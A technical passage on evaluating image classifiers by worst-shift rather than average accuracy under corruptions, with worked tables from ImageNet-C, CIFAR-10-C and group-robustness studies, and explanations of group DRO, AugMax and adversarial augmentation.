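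The mixture of corruptions is often partly known. If no corruption will affect more than a quarter of the pictures, the worst possible mixture applies each of the four hardest corruptions to a quarter of them. The guaranteed accuracy is then the average of the four lowest accuracies, which lies between the minimum and the overall average.

### Higher averages and lower minimums on ImageNet-C

The ImageNet results in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* show how far average and worst-shift accuracy can diverge. Yin and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s on twelve of the fifteen corruptions, applied in memory. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the last three columns calculated from the paper's figures for individual corruptions.

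| Training | Average | Worst | Worst corruption | Average of the four lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.9 | 36.6 | Zoom blur | 40.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 57.4 | 35.8 | Contrast | 43.0 |
| AutoAugment | 58.8 | 34.0 | Zoom blur | 48.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 52.4 | 34.7 | Contrast | 41.0 |
| High-pass filter | 47.9 | 28.3 | Zoom blur | 34.7 |

Three of the four modified networks have a higher average than the ordinary one, and all four have a lower minimum.

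Noise training raised the average by 6.5 points, and the three noise corruptions account for 6.3 of them. Gains and losses on the other nine nearly cancelled out. Zoom blur was the original worst shift, at 36.6%, and since it isn't a kind of noise, worst-shift accuracy couldn't rise above that without transfer. Accuracy on zoom blur barely changed, ending at 36.5%. Accuracy on contrast fell from 44.5% to 35.8%, because noise training makes a network depend more on the low frequencies that contrast changes affect. This made contrast the new worst shift.

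AutoAugment raised accuracy on eleven of the twelve corruptions but lowered it on zoom blur, where accuracy was already lowest.

The low-pass filter was the only change that fixed the original problem, raising accuracy on zoom blur from 36.6% to 41.8%. But it lowered accuracy on contrast by nearly ten points, to 34.7%.

Noise training lowered the minimum by less than a point, which may be due to chance. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, but training the same network twice can also give slightly different results. The safest reading is that noise training failed to raise the minimum. The nine-point loss on contrast is too large to attribute to chance.

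The table also leaves out motion blur, snow and frost, which Yin and colleagues could not apply in memory. Adding a corruption to a test can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the minimums might be lower on the full set of fifteen.

AutoAugment's four lowest accuracies average 8 points higher than those of ordinary training, but its single lowest accuracy is 2.6 points lower. A small change in what developers know about the mixture of shifts can therefore reverse the ranking of the two methods.

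### Average, mCE and minimum rank the same networks differently

On CIFAR-10-C, the three scores disagree even about whether a method helps. The minimums again come from the figures for the individual corruptions.

| Training | Average accuracy | mCE (lower is better) | Worst-shift accuracy | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 100 | 54.3 | Impulse noise |
| Gaussian noise | 82.9 | 98 | 57.0 | Contrast |
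| Adversarial | 81.0 | 108 | 68.8 | Impulse noise |
| AutoAugment | 86.1 | 64 | 70.7 | Pixelation |

AutoAugment has the best average, minimum and mean corruption error (mCE). Noise training has an average 2 points higher than adversarial training but a minimum 12 points lower. Adversarial training has a better average and a much better minimum than ordinary training, but a worse mCE.

Which of the two is better in use depends on how common low contrast is. The noise-trained network is 20 points less accurate on contrast and, on average, 3.5 points more accurate on the other fourteen corruptions. If a share $q$ of the pictures has low contrast and the rest are an equal mixture of the others, the two networks are equally accurate when

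$$3.5\,(1-q) = 20\,q, \qquad q \approx 0.15.$$

The noise-trained network has the higher equal-weight average because contrast counts for only one fifteenth of it, or 7%. If more than about 15% of the pictures have low contrast, the adversarially trained network does better. Adding clean pictures would favour the noise-trained network, which classifies 94% of them correctly, compared with 87% for the adversarially trained one.

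Noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but improved mCE only from 100 to 98. This is because mCE averages error ratios relative to the ordinary network, which made few errors on some corruptions. The table shows error rates in percent for six of the fifteen corruptions.

| Corruption | Error before | Error after | Ratio | Effect on mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10.0 | 28.1 | 2.80 | +12.0 |
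| Contrast | 17.8 | 43.0 | 2.42 | +9.5 |
| Brightness | 5.1 | 7.6 | 1.49 | +3.3 |
| Glass blur | 43.2 | 19.5 | 0.45 | −3.7 |
| Impulse noise | 45.7 | 16.9 | 0.37 | −4.2 |
| Shot noise | 32.3 | 7.7 | 0.24 | −5.1 |

An 18-point rise in errors on fog added 12 to the mCE, while a 25-point fall on shot noise lowered it by only 5. The mCE averages the ratio of the new network's errors to the baseline's on each corruption. That ratio can fall by at most 1, when the new network makes no errors, but it can rise by much more if the baseline made few errors. Without fog and contrast, the mCE would be 73.

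The score therefore gives the least weight to the baseline's worst shift. The effect is weaker on ImageNet-C because AlexNet's error rates are all high, from about 56% on brightness to 92% on impulse noise. The weights there differ by a factor of less than 2, compared with 9 for the CIFAR-10 network. An mCE near 100 can mean that a method changed very little, or that it brought large gains on some corruptions and large losses on others.

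### When noise is the worst shift

Noise training can also raise worst-shift accuracy considerably. In the tests by Rusak and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 was least accurate on impulse noise, so noise training targeted the family that contained the worst shift. The table gives percent accuracy on all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training | Average | Worst | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
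| Ordinary | 39 | 24 | Impulse noise |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 44 | 26 | Glass blur |
| Speckle noise | 46 | 32 | Glass blur |
| AugMix | 48 | 35 | Glass blur |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 49 | 35 | Snow |
| Adversarial noise | 51 | 36 | Snow |
| Adversarial noise and stylized pictures | 52 | 38 | Glass blur |
| Adversarial noise with flecks and stylized pictures | 53 | 37 | Zoom blur |

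The ordinary network's lowest accuracy outside the noise family was 27%, on glass blur. Without transfer, noise training could have raised the minimum from 24% to at most 27%. The minimum reached 35%, so at least 8 of the 11 points gained depended on transfer. Accuracy had to improve on both glass blur and snow for the minimum to reach 35%. It rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur and from 33% to 35% on snow, which became the worst shift.

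Training with patches of noise did not produce this transfer. It raised accuracy on impulse noise from 24% to 42% and average accuracy by about 4 points, but accuracy on glass blur was 26%, slightly below the ordinary network's 27%. Glass blur became the worst shift, so worst-shift accuracy rose only to 26%.

In this table, the minimum rises slightly more than the average, by 14 points compared with 13, from the first row to the best figure in each column. The minimum had more room to improve because noise, the original worst shift, is easy to fix with training, and the methods also helped with glass blur. The network with the highest average doesn't have the highest minimum, but the difference between 37% and 38% is too small to mean much.

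Rusak and colleagues' results differ from those of Yin and colleagues partly because the two studies started with different worst shifts. Both used an ordinary ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of about 76% and measured about 36 to 37% on zoom blur. But on the three kinds of noise, the network scored 42 to 45% when Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, and only 24 to 29% on the JPEG files that Rusak and colleagues used. JPEG compression probably explains much of this gap. How the test images were stored may therefore have determined whether noise or zoom blur was the worst shift, and so whether noise training could raise worst-shift accuracy.

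### Rare but severe failures in vision-language models

Current models can have high average accuracy and still fail badly on a few shifts. Saxena and colleagues tested nine visual question-answering models under 133 combinations of corruption and severity. Their figures imply the following averages for two of the models on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average drop | Largest drop | Lowest accuracy |
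|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 54.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 55.8 |

Molmo2-8B looks more robust when judged by its average drop in accuracy than by its largest. It lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in only about 6 of the 133 settings, but some of those losses were severe. Across the models, the largest drops came from resampling the image or distorting its geometry.

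Failures like these barely change an average over 133 settings. If a model loses 34 points in one setting and nothing in the others, the average falls by a quarter of a point. But if a camera or software resamples every picture in the same harmful way, the full loss applies all the time. In that case, removing the resampling step may be easier than retraining the model.

### Severity and impossible shifts

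A basic objection to worst-shift scoring is that a benchmark's designers decide which shift is worst. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose severities that range "from negligible to pulverizing". Making a corruption stronger pushes accuracy toward chance, so a designer could turn almost any corruption into the worst one. The average also depends on these choices, but less. If strengthening one of fifteen corruptions lowers accuracy on it by 30 points, the average falls by 2 points, while the minimum may fall by as much as 30.

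Worst-shift accuracy can depend heavily on which severities a benchmark includes. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 99.6% for a network that recognises crop diseases, and tests the network on five corruptions at five severities. Accuracy under JPEG compression stayed above 95% through severity 4, then dropped to 68% at severity 5. Accuracy under blur followed a similar pattern, ending at 64%. A benchmark that stopped at severity 4 would have missed both drops.

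Averaged over the severities, increased brightness was the worst shift, lowering accuracy by 43 points. Accuracy already fell to 90% at severity 1 and reached 23.9% at severity 5. Darkening the pictures lowered accuracy slightly less on average but slightly more at severity 5, where it fell to 23.2%.

A severe enough corruption destroys the information needed for the task. If the contrast factor is 0, every picture becomes a uniform grey and every model has to guess. Including this "shift" in a test would give all models the same worst-shift accuracy, making it useless for comparing them. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object.

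It is sensible to leave impossible shifts out of the test, but it is hard to tell which shifts are impossible. Human vision is an imperfect guide, since Yin and colleagues' networks recognised over half of the filtered ImageNet pictures in which people could see almost nothing. A better check is to train a network on the shift itself. If that network does well, the pictures still contain enough information to be classified, and the shift belongs in the test. If it fails, the information may be lost, though a better network might still succeed.

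### Dividing by a baseline or by clean performance

One way to adjust for differences in difficulty between shifts is to divide the model's error rate on each shift by a baseline's, as mCE does, and then take the highest ratio instead of the average. But this changes which shift is worst. The figures below are for the ordinary ResNet-50, with AlexNet as the baseline.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 accuracy | AlexNet accuracy | ResNet-50 error as a share of AlexNet's |
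|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 24 | 8 | 83% |
| Glass blur | 27 | 17 | 89% |
| Elastic distortion | 45 | 35 | 85% |

The network is least accurate on impulse noise, but its corruption error is highest on glass blur. Its corruption error is also higher on elastic distortion than on impulse noise, although it is almost twice as accurate on elastic distortion. Corruption error divides the network's error by AlexNet's, so it is highest where the network has improved least over AlexNet. This may interest someone studying progress in the field, but a user needs to know where the network makes the most mistakes. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do" for adjusting for difficulty. That is reasonable for a rough average, but changing the baseline can change which corruption ranks as worst.

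Another option is to compare each model with its own performance on clean data. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, do this for models that predict air pollution, wind power, electrical transformer readings and road traffic. They simulate eight sensor faults, such as noise, drift, missing data and a sensor stuck at one value. Their score is the largest ratio of a model's error with a fault to its error without one:

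$$\mathcal{D}_w(f) = \max_{p}\ \frac{\text{MSE}_p(f)}{\text{MSE}_{\text{clean}}(f)}.$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the forecasts, and $p$ runs over the eight faults. A model's clean error is the same for every fault, so dividing by it doesn't change which fault is worst. Normalizing by a fixed reference model instead usually did change which fault was worst.

Windmann and colleagues chose the maximum because they had no estimate of how often each fault occurs, and using an average would have meant assuming that all faults are equally common. When they compared the two measures, the same model was the most robust under both on three of the four datasets.

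The ratio also has a weakness, because a model with a large clean error has less accuracy to lose under shift. Three of the models for road traffic show this.

| Model | Clean error | Largest degradation | Error with the worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.684 | 1.18 | 0.806 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 1.27 | 0.728 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.68 | 0.759 |

DLinear degrades the least, but its forecasts are the worst of the three models both with and without a fault, so anyone choosing by the ratio alone would pick the wrong model. Windmann and colleagues therefore report the ratio alongside each model's performance in both conditions.

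### Sampling error lowers the measured minimum

Even if a model is equally accurate on every shift, random error in the test will make some accuracies come out too low and others too high. The minimum picks out one of the low ones. If $\hat{A}_c$ is the measured accuracy on corruption $c$ and its expected value is the true accuracy $A_c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_c \hat{A}_c\big] \;\le\; \min_c A_c.$$

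The measured minimum is therefore too low on average, while the measured average is unbiased. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study the same problem in comparisons of a model's accuracy across groups of people. They show that common measures, such as the gap between the best and worst groups, exaggerate the differences, especially if some groups are small.

The size of the bias is easy to calculate for fifteen shifts with the same true accuracy and independent errors. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula for the expected values of ranked normal draws. For the largest of $n$ draws it becomes

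$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For $n = 15$ the result is about 1.74. By symmetry, the smallest of fifteen measured accuracies is on average 1.74 standard errors below the true value. The table applies this to a true accuracy of 50%.

| Test images per shift | Standard error | Average bias of the minimum | Expected minimum |
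|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 6.1 points | 43.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 49.1% |

With 200 images, a model that is equally accurate under every corruption would have a lowest measured accuracy 6 points below its true accuracy. This bias is usually smaller in practice, because benchmarks apply every corruption to the same images. If those images happen to be hard, all the accuracies fall together, so the gaps between them don't widen. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, for example, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, which reduces it to 4.3 points.

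The bias also depends on how much the model's accuracy varies across shifts. If accuracy on one shift is clearly lower than on the others, chance rarely changes which shift comes last, and the bias almost disappears. The bias is larger when a method brings all the accuracies close together, so in a small test the minimum can understate that method's improvement.

A simple remedy is to use half of the images to find the worst shift and the other half to measure accuracy on it. Because the second half isn't used to choose the shift, the measured accuracy isn't biased downward. It may slightly overestimate the true minimum, since the shift chosen using the first half may not be the worst one.

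Worst-case scores can also vary between training runs, and more test data does not remove this variation. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and hyperparameter search for one of their air-pollution models, PatchTST, with three random seeds. Its error on clean data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but its largest degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. In the second run, the search had picked a version that handled sudden spikes in the data very badly, which its results on clean data did not show. A worst-case score from a single run can therefore be misleading, although 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset varied by at most 0.12.

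### When the average is the better target

The average is the right target if developers know how often each shift occurs and care about the total number of errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich had this case in mind when they defined corruption robustness as an average. A program that sorts holiday photographs may be such a case, because a few more errors on blurred pictures do little harm if there are far fewer elsewhere. Each shift's weight in the average should then be based on how often it occurs in a sample of real pictures.

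Choosing a network by worst-shift accuracy alone can also be a mistake. On ImageNet-C, Yin and colleagues' ordinary network has a worst-shift accuracy of 36.6%, against 34.0% for their network trained with AutoAugment. But the AutoAugment network is 2.6 points less accurate on zoom blur and, on average, 8.8 points more accurate on the other eleven corruptions. If those eleven are equally common, the ordinary network is more accurate overall only when zoom blur affects more than about 77% of the pictures, a mixture that few cameras would produce over a year.

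Over short periods, a single shift often dominates the inputs. A car's camera may record only foggy images for an hour, and a scratched lens will degrade images in the same way until someone replaces it. If a burst of errors in that time could cause an accident, high accuracy on other days doesn't make up for it. In these cases, worst-shift accuracy is a better target than the average, provided that the test includes the shifts the system will meet, at realistic strengths.

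Reporting accuracy on every shift avoids choosing one score for everyone. For the crop-disease network, developers can see from the separate figures that brightness is the problem, which they could address with better exposure or varied brightness in training. Users can also weight the shifts themselves, or look only at the ones they expect. Developers still need a single number if a program will choose between models or adjust a model's weights automatically, and the choice between average and minimum then determines what the program optimizes.

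## Training directly for the worst shift

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training pictures, so a large gain on an easy corruption can outweigh a loss on a hard one. Developers who want high worst-shift accuracy can put the worst shift into the training objective instead. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of pictures with corruptions from family $g$, such as noise or blur, and let $L_g(\theta)$ be a network's average loss on them, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The objective is then

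$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Mathematicians call this a minimax objective because training minimises a maximum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues gave a practical algorithm for it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The approach is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

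### Group DRO step by step

The algorithm gives each family a weight $q_g$ and solves an equivalent problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so its maximum over $q$ is the loss on the worst family. Training then repeats a short cycle.

1. All families start with the same weight.
2. The program measures the loss $\ell_g$ on a small batch of pictures from each family.
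3. It multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The family with the highest loss gains the most.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters to lower the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g \ell_g$, and returns to step 2.

The version by Sagawa and colleagues draws one group at random for each update instead of measuring all of them. Its training time is within 5% of that of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their method changes the group weights gradually, which avoids abrupt jumps from one group to another.

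### What a trade-off costs

Suppose a setting $t$ between 0 and 1 controls how much a network relies on broad areas of light and dark instead of fine detail. Suppose also that its accuracy is $50 + 30t$ percent on noisy images and $80 - 40t$ percent on low-contrast images.

| $t$ | Noise | Contrast | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| 3/7 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
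| 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The average accuracy is $65 - 5t$, so training for the average leads to $t = 0$. The minimum is highest at $t = 3/7$, where the two accuracies are equal. Moving from $t = 0$ to $t = 3/7$ lowers accuracy on contrast by 17.1 points and raises accuracy on noise, and therefore the minimum, by 12.9. The average falls by 2.1 points.

This is a good exchange only if the mixture of corruptions is unknown or changes. If a share $s$ of the pictures is noisy and the rest have low contrast, overall accuracy is

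$$80 - 30s + (70s - 40)\,t.$$

If $s$ is known, $t = 0$ is best when $s$ is below 4/7 (57%), and $t = 1$ is best when it is above. At least one of these two settings always does as well as the compromise or better, but the compromise has 62.9% accuracy for every mixture.

The same formula explains why group DRO keeps changing the weights. If the weights are fixed, training ends at $t = 0$ or $t = 1$, unless the weight on noise is exactly 4/7, in which case all settings tie. Group DRO starts with equal weights. At $t = 0$ the error rates are 0.5 and 0.2. With these as the losses and $\eta = 1$, the first update raises the weight on noise to

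$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.5}}{0.5\,e^{0.5} + 0.5\,e^{0.2}} \approx 0.574,$$

which is just above 4/7, so a higher $t$ now lowers the weighted loss. The weight on noise keeps growing until contrast becomes the worse of the two, and then it shrinks again, so $t$ swings around 3/7. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the average of the parameters over $T$ steps approaches the best worst-case solution, with an expected error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the case rests on experiments.

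### Results on groups of photographs and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on groups within ordinary data, not on corruptions. In Waterbirds, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combine a bird with a background. The training pictures usually show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore score well by using the background, but it then fails on waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are the smallest group. In MultiNLI, a language model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

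The table compares ordinary training, training with fixed weights that compensate for differences in group size, and group DRO. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

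Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Training with fixed group weights did nearly as well on the two image tasks but failed on MultiNLI, where the network did very well on the rare group but lost accuracy on others.

These gains depend on stopping the network from memorising its training data. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA for the usual time, both ordinary training and group DRO produced networks that classified almost every training picture correctly, even in the worst group. The largest group loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had nothing left to reduce, and both networks scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, the networks could not memorise the data. Ordinary training then fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one and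 scored 37.8% on it, while group DRO scored 86.7%.

### How worst groups differ from worst shifts

Worst-group accuracy and worst-shift accuracy are each the lowest accuracy over a fixed list of groups or shifts, which is also the lowest accuracy over all mixtures of the items on that list. But the two settings differ in three ways, so it is risky to expect the same gains on corruptions.

Groups can be very unequal in size, and much of the benefit of group DRO comes from giving more weight to those that ordinary training almost ignores. With corruptions, a program can generate as many noisy pictures as blurred ones. A network trained on equal numbers of pictures from each corruption family has no neglected minority, so the minimax objective has less to correct.

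Each group in these datasets also contains only one label. A network that predicts "blond" more often does better on both blond groups and worse on both dark-haired groups, so some trade-off between groups is unavoidable. In a corruption benchmark, by contrast, every corruption is applied to the same labeled pictures, and a better network can improve on all of them at once.

The largest difference is that group DRO trains on examples from every group in the test, which corruption benchmarks discourage. If developers keep the test corruptions out of training, group DRO can directly raise accuracy only on the worst corruption family used in training, and any gain on the worst test corruption depends on transfer.

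### Searching for the hardest augmentation

Some methods avoid a fixed list of families and search for a harmful alteration of each picture. Their objective is stricter than the one for families, because the worst alteration may differ from picture to picture:

$$\max_c\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(c(x)),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_c\ \mathcal{L}(f(c(x)),y)\Big].$$

If noise makes a network misclassify one of two pictures and blur makes it misclassify the other, accuracy is 50% under each corruption. An opponent who can choose the corruption for each picture reduces accuracy to zero. Choosing per picture is always at least as damaging as applying one corruption to every picture, so a low loss against this opponent guarantees a low loss on the worst corruption, as long as the search covers that corruption.

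*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of a picture in random proportions. AugMax still picks the alterations at random but adjusts the proportions to raise the network's loss. The adjustment stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer, or after five to ten steps. Because the blends vary more than usual, Wang and colleagues also added normalisation layers that treat clean and altered pictures separately. On ImageNet, training took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, whereas standard adversarial training took about ten times as long.

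Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 89.0% with AugMix to 90.7% with AugMax for a WideResNet, and from 89.1% to 92.1% for a larger network. The new layers account for part of the gain, since AugMix with the same layers reached 89.7% on the WideResNet. On ImageNet-C the gain was only 0.4 points. These averages don't show whether accuracy on the worst corruption improved.

Making training pictures harder can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that chose the strength of each operation adversarially and added a warping attack. It averaged 38.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training and 64.0% for AugMax, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 78.0% to 56.6%. A search for the worst case needs limits, because otherwise the network trains on pictures too damaged or unusual to learn much from.

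### Average and worst accuracy with adversarial augmentation

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, give errors for each corruption, from which both the average and the minimum follow. Their method, AdversarialAugment (AdA), passes each picture through a second network that normally reproduces or sharpens pictures. If $\phi$ stands for this generator's parameters, the method looks for a small change $\delta$ to them that makes the output as hard as possible for the classifier:

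$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\nu}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The limit $\nu$ is relative to the size of the parameters in each layer. If the output still differs too much from the original, the program blends the two until the picture is recognisable again. DeepAugment makes similar changes to generators, but at random.

The table shows the effect of adding AdA to four kinds of training. In these tests, AdA uses a generator built to increase image resolution, the classifiers are ResNet-50s, and the ImageNet images are 128 pixels wide. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-shift accuracy, in percent.

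| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C with AdA | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C with AdA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 / 46.8 | 84.5 / 68.3 | 35.0 / 19.9 | 37.2 / 22.0 |
| AugMix | 87.7 / 72.7 | 90.6 / 82.7 | 39.4 / 24.4 | 42.0 / 26.2 |
| DeepAugment | 88.1 / 81.3 | 87.6 / 82.3 | 43.2 / 31.0 | 48.6 / 33.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 / 87.7 | 92.2 / 88.8 | 45.9 / 28.0 | 50.0 / 35.5 |

AdA raised the minimum accuracy in all eight comparisons and the average in seven. With AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, the minimum rose by 10 points and the average by 3. The exception was DeepAugment on CIFAR-10-C, where the minimum rose by a point but the average fell slightly. We would expect this trade-off from a minimax objective, but differences this small may be chance.

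Random augmentation was less reliable. On ImageNet-C, adding AugMix to DeepAugment raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.9% but lowered minimum accuracy from 31.0% to 28.0%, because accuracy on JPEG compression fell by 8 points. AdA more than reversed that 8-point drop.

Searching over the generator's parameters works better than changing them at random. On CIFAR-10-C, random changes gave an average accuracy of 71.7% and a minimum of 50.1%, little better than ordinary training. A two-step search raised these figures to 82.1% and 71.5%. Four steps raised the minimum further, to 73.8%, but with ten steps it fell to 68.3%.

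Training against a worst case can lower accuracy on the worst shift. When Calian and colleagues used four generators together on ImageNet, without other augmentation, average accuracy rose from 35.0% to 40.5%, but accuracy on impulse noise, already the worst shift, fell from 19.9% to 16.9%. Two of the generators, each used alone, cut it to 7.2% and 5.6%. The method prepares the classifier for the worst images its generators can make, which may not include impulse noise.

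### A proof that some kinds of robustness conflict

Even if the search covers every relevant perturbation, training may not produce a network that withstands them all. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple task. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Its first feature equals the label with probability $p_0$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features are normal draws with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is here a small constant. Each of these $d$ features is weak evidence of the label, but their sum is strong evidence.

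One attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$. Another can change the features by a total of 2, which is enough to reverse the first feature. With $d = 100$, $\eta = 0.2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, two natural rules have the following accuracies.

| Rule | No attack | Small change to every feature | Total change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sign of the first feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Use the sign of the sum of the others | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% |

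Each rule resists one attack but fails badly under the other, and no other rule can resist both. If the first attacker lowers each weak feature by $2\eta$ on examples with the label $+1$, the weak features then have mean $-\eta$, while the first feature is still usually $+1$. If the second attacker reverses the first feature on examples with the label $-1$, that feature is also usually $+1$, and the weak features again have mean $-\eta$. The two sets of attacked examples have identical distributions but opposite labels, so a classifier's error rates on them must add up to 1. The same argument works with the labels exchanged. Averaged over the two attacks, the error rate is therefore at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

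The conflict between robustness to different attacks is less extreme on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against two types of attack, using either the more harmful one for each picture (a minimax objective) or both equally. Networks trained against only one attack reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against their respective attacks. If the two goals didn't conflict, one network could have reached 66.2% against an attacker free to choose between the attacks. Against that attacker, the minimax network reached 61.1% and the equally trained network 59.4%. With 1,000 test pictures, this 1.7-point gap is too small to show that the minimax objective was better.

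Both networks classified all their attacked training pictures correctly, so they had the same memorisation problem that Sagawa and colleagues found in group DRO. Some of the 5-point shortfall may therefore come from too little data or regularisation rather than an unavoidable conflict.

Resisting each attack separately also doesn't ensure resistance to a combination. A network trained against both small pixel changes and rotations and shifts scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one of the two types, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker form of each.

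The proof is about attacks tailored to each example, so it doesn't establish that random noise and low contrast must conflict. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, but varied augmentation has raised accuracy on noise and contrast together. So the straight-line trade-off between noise and contrast in the worked example may describe one training method more than a limit on all networks.

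### Shifts that training does not cover

A worst-case method can guarantee robustness only to shifts that it can represent in training. Calian and colleagues formally state that if the image generators used in training can produce every corruption that occurs in use without changing the correct label, a classifier that makes no errors on the worst generated images also makes none in use.

They checked the condition by adjusting two generators to imitate each CIFAR-10-C corruption as closely as possible. The imitations were good for most corruptions but poor for brightness and snow. Yet AdA raised accuracy on snow from 75.9% to 87.1% and on brightness from 89.9% to 93.0%. Transfer can therefore improve accuracy outside the covered set, but the objective doesn't guarantee it, as the fall on impulse noise shows.

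Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculated the error that shifts absent from training can cause in linear regression. Their model predicts a number from several inputs, whose values shift between environments. If only the first input shifts during training, the data show how the outcome responds to a shift in that input, but its response to shifts in the others remains uncertain. The worst-case error is then only partly identified, because several possible relationships between the inputs and the outcome fit the training data and imply different errors in use.

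Let $\beta$ be the model's coefficients, and let $R^\top\beta$ be the part of them that lies in directions where shifts occur in use but not in training. These unseen shifts add

$$\gamma'\,\big(C + \|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2$$

to the worst-case squared error. Here $\gamma'$ measures the strength of the unseen shifts, and $C$ limits how large the unknown part of the true relationship can be. With $C = 1$ and $\|R^\top\beta\| = 0.5$, the added error is $2.25\gamma'$. A model that ignores the unseen directions reduces it to $\gamma'$, and no method can reduce it further. Ignoring them also discards useful information, so it is the best choice only when the unseen shifts are strong.

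Kostin and colleagues then predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three related genes. The training data combined normal cells with cells in which biologists had disabled one of the three. When the test cells had the same gene disabled, two methods that protect against the kinds of shift seen across the training environments did best. Once some of the test cells had a different gene disabled, both did worse than ordinary regression. A method that allows for shifts in unseen directions did better, and its lead grew with the share of such cells. Image classifiers are not linear, so the result may not carry over to them, but it shows that protection against known shifts can be worse than no protection when new ones appear.

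### When the worst group itself changes

A group seen in training can also look different at test time. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this on CelebA by including only blond men without glasses in that group's training data and only blond men with glasses in its test data. They left the other groups unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. PDE starts training with a balanced set of groups and adds the remaining data in stages.

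| Method | Original CelebA | Blond men shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | 90.4 | 72.1 |

PDE had the highest worst-group accuracy on the original data, but that accuracy fell by 34.7 points after the shift. PDE's results varied widely over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points, but group DRO also lost almost 30 points. Average accuracy barely changed, falling from 92.0% to 91.6% for PDE, because blond men make up only about 1% of the data.

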